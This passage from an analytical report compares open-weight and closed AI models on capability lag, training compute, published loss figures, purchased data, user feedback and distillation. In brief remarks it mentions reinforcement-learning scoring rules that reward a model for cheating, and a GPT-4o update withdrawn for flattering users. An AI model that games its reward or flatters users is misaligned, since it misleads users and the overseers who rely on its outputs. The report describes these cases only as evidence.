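The two indexes show different trends. On the ECI, Kimi K3 was much further behind than Llama 3.1 or DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. On the Progress Index, R1 had the longest lag of the three. Small differences in score explain some of this. Llama 3.1 scored only 0.2 points above GPT-4o on the ECI, so the rule pairs it instead with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out five weeks after GPT-4o. If Llama had scored slightly lower, the ECI would have given a lag of 71 days, as the Progress Index does. R1 fell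 between two of OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini from September 2024 and o1 from December. The ECI lag of 34 days is measured from the release of o1, and the Progress Index lag of 130 days from the release of o1-mini.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and scored higher than Ergo (337 against 323), so Ergo did not change the open-weight frontier. Ergo's 175 days therefore do not mean that the gap widened in December.

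Raschka's figure of 93 days for K3.1 Pro counts the time from the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the model it matched, to December 3. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, and Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights 64 days later, so the lag at release was 64 days. The other 29 days are the time that then passed without a better open-weight model. The figure grows by one each day until an open-weight developer releases something better, and then it drops.

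This running lag therefore grows each day until a new open-weight model sets a record, then drops. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro followed 100 days later. If no other open-weight model overtook K3 in between, the running lag climbed to 195 days before it fell to 64. Epoch AI's May 2026 average is also a running lag, because it averages over every day. It should be longer than an average of lags at release by about half the usual wait between record-setting open-weight models. Epoch AI's 4 months is a running lag and Raschka's 64 days is a lag at release, so the difference between them does not show that the gap halved during 2026.

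### Do open-weight models catch up twice as fast in each era?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap between closed and open-weight models opens and closes in cycles, so a single trend line is the wrong way to describe it. In their account, a closed laboratory moves ahead with a research advance, and the gap closes as other developers work out what it did. They distinguish three eras: early scaling from 2022 to 2024, reasoning from 2024 to 2025, and agents since then. For each era, they chose a set of benchmarks, set the best result to 100 and averaged the scores. They measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that had opened the era.

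Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up has halved with each era, from early scaling to reasoning to agents. The early-scaling tests covered school mathematics, short programming problems and general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 on them in 2023, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open-weight models closed that gap only with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The reasoning era began with o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 came within 12.1 points of o1-preview, and an updated R1 matched it in May 2025, 8.5 months after its release. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 4.8 months after that model's release, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

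Three eras give only two ratios, and both are uncertain. The fall from 8.5 months to 4.8 is about 44%, close to a halving, but the fall from 8.5 to 6 is only about 29%. Cloutier and colleagues start the agent era with Opus 4.5 because most experts regard it as the first reliable agent, although GPT-5.2 did better on the chosen tests. They are open about such choices, and say they picked benchmarks by "personal taste and popularity".

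Other tests give different catch-up times for the same eras. On the ECI, the original DeepSeek-R1 scored about 4 points higher than o1-preview. That would end the second catch-up in January 2025, after 4.3 months instead of 8.5, and make the third era slower than the second. The estimate for the first era is even less certain. Llama 2 70B scored 113.6 on the ECI, slightly more than the 113.0 of the GPT-3.5 Turbo version from five weeks earlier. Both scores have error margins of several points, but they don't show the wide gap that Cloutier and colleagues found.

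Even if the catch-up times are right, they may reflect the pace of releases more than the distance between the two groups. Leading closed models came out every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. The second era's catch-up time of 8.5 months therefore spans about two closed releases, while the third era's 4.8 months spans nearly three. Open-weight models can take less time than before to match the model that opened an era and still be just as many releases behind the current leader.

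Cloutier and colleagues consider the objection that closed laboratories now delay releasing their models for safety testing, which makes open-weight models seem to catch up faster. They answer that such delays are not new, since OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They also warn against reading too much into scores. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their composite score, but they prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

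ECI scores fit the idea of repeated jumps and recoveries better than they fit the halving. The gap was 1 point on September 11, 2024, and o1-mini widened it to nearly 8 the next day. R1 cut the gap from almost 10 points to 3 in January 2025. It had grown to more than 11 by June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and Kimi K3 then reduced it to 5. But these swings do not closely match the eras. Opus 4.5 did not raise the ECI frontier, because Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier, had scored 3 points higher. The gap widened through 2025 and early 2026 in many small steps, as closed developers released better models more often than open-weight developers did.

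### Is the lag still shrinking?

Open-weight models have been catching up with closed models on at least one widely used index. In June 2026, Dborin (2026) showed in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* that their lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had fallen steadily since the summer of 2024. A straight line through the data reached zero on the date in the title. Dborin rightly did not take the forecast seriously. Across 18 separate benchmarks that Artificial Analysis reports, the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under 5 months. The lag in coding had dropped from 15 months to one or two, but on most other benchmarks it had risen moderately. On the forecast date, Raschka found K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

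*How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a short analysis from the same month, applied a similar method to the ECI and did not find the sharp drop in the lag that the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shows. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimated that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on that index, whereas its ECI score implies a lag of almost seven months.

In the ECI data from September 2026, the lag looks steady. After the original R1, ten models set new open-weight records, from the updated R1 in May 2025 to Kimi K3 in July 2026. They trailed closed models by an average of 168 days, or about five and a half months, with individual lags from 100 to 229 days. The first five averaged 172 days and the last five 164, a difference too small to indicate a trend given how much the lags vary between models.

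Two other sources find that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has widened since. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since on both the public and the private tests, although some of the older scores come from the developers. The investor Tunguz describes a similar pattern on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Closed models led by a wide margin in 2023, the two groups ran close together for nearly a year after R1, and closed models pulled away again in 2026. Part of the growth since R1 may reflect how unusually good R1 was for its date, since a trend measured from an exceptional model tends to look worse afterwards.

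Some evidence suggests that the gap is narrowing. AISI measured a cyber lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In Mozilla's analysis of the METR data, the length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates lasted, open-weight models would catch up in less than a year. But the faster gains in coding and long computer tasks have not shortened the overall lag on the ECI, which covers many more kinds of task.

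Open-weight models came much closer to closed ones between early 2023 and mid-2024. When OpenAI released GPT-4, the best open-weight model on the ECI was Meta's LLaMA-65B, which scored more than 16 points lower. By July 2024 the gap was 1 point. Since 2025 open-weight models have lagged by roughly three to seven months, and the lag rises and falls with individual releases. Coding is the main area where they have kept gaining.

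### Why a steady lag can mean a wider gap

If the closed frontier rises at g points a year and open-weight models follow the same path L months later, the score gap is

G = g × L / 12

According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 a year since. An open model six months behind the closed frontier therefore trails by 7 points now, up from 3 before.

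A gap of 7 points takes 14 months to cover at 6 points a year, but 6 months at 14 points a year. So when both groups speed up this much, catch-up times fall by more than half, even if open-weight models start each period the same number of points behind. This could explain much of the shortening that Cloutier and colleagues report, and some of the difference between the year-long lags of 2024 and the shorter ones since.

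For the lag to stay constant, open-weight models must also improve as fast as closed ones. Whether they have depends on which model you start from. The best open-weight score rose by 14 points a year between Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and Kimi K3 two years later, the same as the closed trend. Between DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, it rose by just under 12 points a year. At that rate, the score gap would grow by more than 2 points a year.

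## How much of the closed labs' lead comes from training compute?

Since 2025 the best open-weight models have stayed a few months behind a frontier that rises by about 14 ECI points a year. The usual explanation is that closed laboratories have far more compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that compute matters most in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and that better methods probably can't make up for having a tenth as much. Epoch AI calls developers in that position compute-poor, and most open-weight developers fit the description.

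A lab can use extra compute for a larger final training run or to test more ideas beforehand. Internal data that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December 2026 make the size of the final run look less important than many outsiders had assumed.

### Scaling laws

Developers judge a base model by its loss on text it has not seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each next token in the text, so better predictions give a lower loss.

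In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained several hundred models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results. Such formulas are called scaling laws:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. Extra parameters shrink only the middle term and extra data only the last term, so a developer with more compute should increase both. If it divides the compute optimally between them, the part of the loss above E shrinks in proportion to C^−0.15, where C is the training compute. Ten times the compute removes about 30% of that part, and a hundred times removes about half.

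Returns to training compute diminish, but predictably enough that a lab can forecast a larger run's performance before paying for it. A rival with the same methods and data but a tenth of the compute would have about 40% more avoidable loss. The formula behind this estimate covers only pretraining and assumes that methods stay fixed.

### Counting the operations in a training run

For an open-weight model whose developer publishes its size and the amount of training data, anyone can estimate the training compute:

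C ≈ 6 × N × D

Running a token forward through the network takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. To adjust the weights, the training algorithm then works backwards through the network, calculating how the error depends on each layer's inputs and on each weight. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, bringing the total to six per parameter. In a mixture of experts, N is the number of active parameters.

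Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If training achieves 40% of that, the run takes 2.1 million chip-hours, or about nine days on 10,000 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $4 million.

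The rule leaves out reinforcement learning, which takes about two operations per active parameter for every token the model generates and roughly six more for every token it trains on. It also leaves out the compute used for everything the developer tried before the final run.

### Estimates for open-weight and closed models

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many models and states its confidence in each record. The scores in the last column come from its May 2026 ECI data.

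| Model | Released | Type | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open-weight | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open-weight | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | July 2025 | Open-weight | 4.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 145.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 144.9 |
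| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 142.0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 126.0 |

By these figures, OpenAI used 11 times as much compute for GPT-5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5, and 16 times as much as DeepSeek did for V3.2, which fits the compute argument well. But Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took an estimated 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher when it came out half a year later. Epoch AI suspects that xAI's models were inefficient for their size. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about three times as much compute as the company's smaller reasoning model and scored about the same, though Qwen3-Max's score has a wide margin of error.

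Compute estimates are much less certain for closed models than for open-weight ones, because outsiders have to infer model size and the amount of training data from prices, speeds and chip purchases. Epoch AI's guess of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's o1, ten times its figure for DeepSeek-R1, assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that reinforcement learning added little compute. Epoch AI lists no compute figure for the 2026 flagships Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, or for the open-weight Kimi K2.6.

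A tenfold gap in training compute alone would put open-weight models further behind than they are. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, a common estimate, a follower using the leader's methods with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present capability in log 10 / log 3 years, or about 2.1 years. If the follower's compute also grew fourfold a year, it would take log 10 / log 12 years, or about 11 months. Record-setting open-weight models since R1 have trailed by five and a half months on average. So either the followers get more capability from each operation, for instance by learning from the leaders' outputs, or the gap in training compute is smaller than estimated.

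### Most research compute goes to experiments

The final training run uses only a small part of a lab's compute. According to Epoch AI, most of the compute that labs buy goes to experiments, such as testing designs, mixtures of training data and ways of scoring answers. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), also spend far more on experiments than on final runs. Although they can read their rivals' papers, they still need experiments to find out what works.

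In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

By a rough calculation, a final training run takes only a small share of this spending. On the same assumptions as for Kimi K2, a run of 10^26 operations takes 69 million H100-hours and costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent in that quarter. The assumptions seem about right. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes out at $46 million, and Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", according to a note by Mollick that Willison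 quotes. Even if a 10^26 run cost five times as much, it would take only 7% of the quarter's spending. The rest pays for serving customers and for research.

Anthropic has published a little about how it divides its research compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that laboratories should report. The company's reason, quoted in Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, is that compute is among the easiest inputs to verify. In the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, work led by AI systems used about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Neither figure shows how much went to experiments and how much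 to final training runs, and a single week can be unrepresentative if a large run is under way.

There are reasons to think that a larger experiment budget produces better methods. One is that some improvements give large gains only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts saves 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A laboratory that can run only small tests might drop such an idea. Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI and Google, which have long had abundant compute, developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

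But these companies also had more money for staff. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living, so a better record of discoveries could come from hiring as well as from chips. DeepSeek has also produced influential methods on a small budget.

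Part of the lag would remain even if compute were equal. Epoch AI points out that a follower who learned a new model's recipe on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own version. That is more than half of open-weight models' typical lag of five and a half months.

A large stock of chips does not by itself put a company at the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI estimates that the share was probably still under half with the labs inside Google and Meta included. Most AI chips were therefore used for something other than developing frontier models. But the leading labs' share has been rising, because OpenAI and Anthropic have added compute faster than the world as a whole.

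### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives the company's loss figures since 2023. Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had released OpenAI's figures in November. Pachocki wanted laboratories to agree on limits on loss and stay within them until they could better monitor their models.

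Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capability, so training compute is now a much poorer guide to a model's strength than loss is. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the disclosure, also reports a statement by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, many of them far fewer, and that outsiders had often overestimated the compute. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, even if it did not limit the pace of its own research.

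Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models count as frontier models. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering it to 10^25, and the disclosure supports that position.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, citing a clarification by McCandlish. So most of these models did not have a huge, uncounted second stage of training on top of a modest pretraining run.

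The word "most" allows for exceptions, and those exceptions may be the models that matter here. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of closed models from prices and hardware, replied to backslashN that Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and probably Opus 5.5 could have used more than 10^26 operations. Fable 5.2 has the highest public ECI score of any Claude model. Nesov expects the next, larger Claude model to need about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, and Anthropic has postponed that model's pretraining to January 2027.

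Nesov's revised estimate for the Opus 4 models shows how an outside estimate can go wrong. The original guess was 3 × 10^26 operations, based on 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. The new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens in all, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 operations by the 6ND rule, about a quarter of the earlier figure. But the estimated number of H100s only halved, from 50,000 to 25,000, because the first guess assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which these chips perform twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic assumed in the second. Operation counts are therefore an imperfect measure of the hardware a lab needs.

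A limit of 10^26 is also high by the standards of open-weight models. It is 17 times Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, so a Claude model at half the limit would still have had nearly nine times as much compute. The disclosure is compatible with a tenfold gap in final runs. What it does undermine is the idea that a laboratory needs runs on the scale of Grok 4's to lead. It also casts some doubt on the other estimates for closed models. If Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5 were four times too high, as Nesov's was for Opus, OpenAI would have used less than three times as much compute as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5. (Nobody has shown that it is too high. Anthropic's statement covers only its own models.)

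### Lower loss does not always mean a better model

The published loss figures are a more direct test of whether large pretraining runs explain the lead. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, as reported by 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
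| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI measured loss on its private codebase, so its figures can't be compared with Anthropic's. Within each company, though, models in the table with nearly the same loss differ widely in capability. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart, nearly three times the average gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models in early 2026. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gain to reinforcement learning.

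GPT-4.5 is the clearest evidence that the biggest pretraining run doesn't always produce the best model. OpenAI made it larger than its predecessors, and it predicted text better than o3, but it scored 12 points lower than o3. The difference in loss is small. If the figures are natural logarithms per token, GPT-4.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 42%, compared with 41% for o3.

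*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. This may help explain why open-weight developers could keep up. They had to match a new training method, which DeepSeek did within weeks of o1's full release, rather than a series of ever larger pretraining runs.

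*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line with one bend to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Anthropic's loss was also flat across three Sonnet models in 2024 and early 2025, then dropped sharply. Capability has not accelerated nearly as much, which again suggests that a given drop in loss does not produce a fixed gain in capability.

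Some of the bend could come from how OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI admits that the test set is small, and Mowshowitz says the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. If the acceleration is real, larger runs and better methods could both have contributed. Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods in 2026 improved models as much as tripling the compute would have. If that is right and Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer with the new methods could match it with 10^26, which would still be 17 times the compute of Kimi K2.5.

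All 13 models in OpenAI's data are its own. OpenAI could measure any published Kimi or DeepSeek base models on the same code, which would help show whether open-weight models trail mainly in pretraining or in later stages. Loss alone can't settle the question, because it doesn't capture advances outside pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the neglect of such advances among the weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledged.

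### Reinforcement learning and the research budget

Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This makes it harder to test how much of the closed labs' lead comes from compute, because the advantage then depends less on a single training run, whose compute outsiders can estimate, and more on total research compute, which they can hardly see.

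Reinforcement learning is a good example. The final training of most 2026 Claude models, including reinforcement learning, takes under 10^26 operations. But Anthropic runs thousands of environments, which are tasks with a procedure for scoring the model's attempts, and it has to test whether each one teaches the model something useful. A flawed scoring rule can reward a model for cheating. A laboratory with more compute can try more environments and discard more failures, and the training compute of the released model doesn't include any of that work.

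The argument that experiments are the main cause of the lead is plausible but indirect. If better algorithms have driven most recent progress, and finding them takes compute, a lab with ten times the compute should find more of them. But a follower that learns which of a leader's ideas worked can skip many of the failures, so each dollar it spends on research may buy more progress.

Comparing budgets and lags over time would be a better test, but there is little data. Epoch AI has too little information on companies' total compute to chart the gap, so it uses estimates of training compute, where the gap has grown moderately. It weakly guesses that the overall compute gap has stayed about the same, and that open-weight and Chinese models have therefore stayed roughly the same distance behind. This is consistent with the compute argument but gives it little independent support, because the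 compute gap is itself a guess. If Anthropic's lead in spending over its open-weight rivals has grown since 2025, the steady lag would be evidence against a close link between budgets and capability.

### AI-assisted research as an amplifier

Compute may matter more in future because labs now use AI models to do research. A company with more chips can run more copies of its best model to write experiments, analyse results and improve the next model. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the gains from using AI this way were perhaps noticeable but not decisive. It warned that they could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

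*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from earlier in 2026, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller partly because engineering is only part of researchers' work and their experiments also need compute. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

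Later evidence points to a larger effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, as AP (2026) reported in November. The finding is unusually hard for others to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also says that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

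A simple model shows how AI tools could favour laboratories with more compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model about another author's post, sets it out as

progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles what researchers can do, a laboratory that also doubles its research compute doubles its rate of progress. Without more chips, the laboratory speeds up by only 46%, because its researchers have more ideas than they can test. These figures depend on exponents that are guesses, and a laboratory short of chips might learn to choose its experiments better.

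Open-weight developers can use the same tools to some extent. They can run their own models and, where the sellers allow it, rent closed ones, but they don't have access to the models that closed laboratories keep to themselves. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2 on the company's index, and Anthropic's staff were already using it.

If a closed lab worked twice as fast as its rivals, its lead would grow quickly. Record-setting open-weight models lagged closed models by about as much in mid-2026 as a year earlier, so no advantage of that size had shown up by then. However, METR's estimate is for October 2026, and faster research takes time to affect released models.

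## Do data and users give closed labs a lead, and can distillation copy it?

Besides extra chips, closed labs have text, training tasks and records of how people use their models. An open-weight developer can find much of the text elsewhere and buy some of the tasks, but it can get usage records only by attracting users. Distillation, which means training on another model's answers, gives the developer some of the benefit of a closed lab's data without access to the data itself.

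### Text for pretraining

Most pretraining text comes from the public internet, and open-weight developers have plenty of it. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, more than twice Kimi K2's total and more than Nesov's guess of 27 trillion for the Claude Opus 4 models. By the formula DeepMind fitted in 2022, doubling the tokens removes about 18% of the loss that comes from limited data (1 − 2^−0.28) and none of the loss that comes from limited model size. More text of the same quality would therefore help only modestly.

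Closed labs have some text that others lack. Google owns YouTube and has scanned books for two decades. OpenAI pays publishers for their archives, and a US court found in June 2025 that Anthropic had bought millions of printed books and scanned them. Outsiders can't tell how much this text helps, because the companies don't publish results with and without it. Much of the value also comes from processing the text, which takes compute. Moonshot had a model reword some of Kimi K2's training text to reuse good passages.

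### Tasks for reinforcement learning

A coding task for reinforcement learning might consist of a copy of a real software project with a bug in it, tools to edit and run the code, and tests that pass only when the bug is fixed. Writing a good task is slow because the tests have to accept every correct fix and reject every cheat.

A task also stops being useful for training once the model always succeeds at it, because the algorithm compares better and worse attempts at the same task. If the model succeeds with probability p, the variance of a pass-or-fail score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.01 when it succeeds 99% of the time. A frontier laboratory must therefore keep finding harder tasks.

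TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such tasks over the following year. That would pay for about seven training runs of 10^26 operations, at the rough estimate of $140 million each given earlier.

Chinese developers seem to have bought much less outside data. Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that publishes open models, visited Chinese laboratories in April 2026. In *Open models recap*, he recalls finding it "kind of shocking" how little outside data they seemed to use. By July he was hearing about new data companies in China and laboratories that wanted to buy data. His co-host Florian Brand, who was on the same trip, doubts that the laboratories told their visitors everything.

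Labs that wait to buy data may pay far less for it. In *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Shao passes on an account from a researcher in Beijing. According to the researcher, American labs pay tens of millions of dollars, perhaps even $100 million, for an unusual dataset and get exclusive use of it for a time. Chinese labs wait for the exclusivity to end, then buy the same data two or three months later for a tenth or a twentieth of the price. This is one person's hearsay. If it is right, a follower would trail by some months even with as many chips as the leader, but would pay far less to keep up.

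Lambert told Shao that data companies also produce cheaper material aimed at well-known benchmarks and sell it to several customers. That could help explain why open-weight models lag by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

The cost of scoring may also explain why the gap varies by subject. Open-weight models have gained most in coding, where tasks are fairly cheap to build because public code often comes with tests. But a script can't judge a legal brief. Lambert expects Anthropic and OpenAI to pull ahead in law, health care and finance, where the people who can build and grade tasks charge hundreds of dollars an hour, because he doubts that Chinese laboratories will pay them. He thinks tests of professional work already show a wider gap. This pattern fits the view that bought tasks matter, but professional work also draws on broad knowledge, which favours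 larger models anyway.

### Records of real use

The clearest public evidence that usage data helps a developer comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a coding model built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor says about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. It also says it collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into training rewards, and releases an updated version as often as every five hours.

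Composer 2 can't show how much of the improvement came from users, because Cursor also trained it on a great many artificial tasks. An older Cursor model gives a cleaner measurement. It suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and Cursor retrained it on whether people accepted the suggestions. In an example from the company's engineers, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one costs 0.25, and making no suggestion earns nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns on average

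0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training favours suggestions only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. In September 2025 Cursor reported that the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions and that the acceptance rate was 28% higher.

Cursor combined downloaded weights with data from its own customers, so closed developers aren't the only ones who can benefit from user data. But Moonshot, which built the base model, doesn't automatically get that data, and it doesn't see what people type when they run Kimi on their own machines or through an outside host. Any developer that publishes its weights, including an American one, would have the same disadvantage.

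General conversation gives a much noisier training signal than code suggestions that users accept. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and it partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic also promise not to train on business customers' data by default, which rules out some of the most useful records.

Serving users also takes chips and staff attention. Brand points out that OpenAI has to serve a billion people and Anthropic has to serve many corporate customers, while Chinese labs don't have to do either. Lambert adds that supporting corporate customers changes how a lab's staff spend their time. No closed lab appears to have published a comparison of a frontier model trained with and without its users' data, so how much the data helps is unknown. It probably helps products like Cursor's, where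 every user reaction is easy to interpret, more than it helps general ability.

### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or requests to change a program, and sends each one to a stronger model, called the teacher, often several times. It then filters the answers. Software can check a final number or run a program's tests, and another model can score answers that can't be checked automatically. The developer fine-tunes its own model, called the student, on the answers that remain.

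The fine-tuning step works like pretraining, with the teacher's answers as the text. For a prompt x and an answer consisting of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the algorithm minimises

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token.

Training the student only on the teacher's correct solutions can make the training set better than the teacher's typical answer. If the teacher solves a problem half the time, four independent attempts will include at least one correct solution with probability 1 − 0.5^4, or 94%.

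Distillation originally meant training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens. A sampled answer carries less information because it shows only which token the teacher picked each time. For this reason, Epoch AI considers it inaccurate to call training on sampled answers "distillation", but this usage has become standard.

A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), gives several examples of Chinese teams training models on the output of US ones. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported that they used GPT-4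 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times.

### Using a stronger model as a judge

A stronger model can also grade a weaker model's attempts, and the grades then serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. The weaker model gets perhaps one number for an attempt thousands of tokens long, and none of the stronger model's writing to imitate, so it has to find good solutions itself.

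Analysts disagree about how much this matters. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that distillation becomes more valuable as reinforcement learning grows, because Chinese labs can use the best American models to grade their own models' attempts. Lambert replies that large runs involve too many attempts to grade this way. He recalls that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used something like 20 to 40 million attempts in one final run, and says that grading them all with a leading closed model would be slow and extremely expensive.

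A rough calculation partly supports Lambert. If the judge read 30 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each, at $5 per million tokens, it would cost $7.5 million, nearly twice the estimated cost of pretraining Kimi K2. A well-funded laboratory could afford that once, but probably not for every experiment. Lambert also doubts that the strongest general model would grade better than a smaller judge designed for the task.

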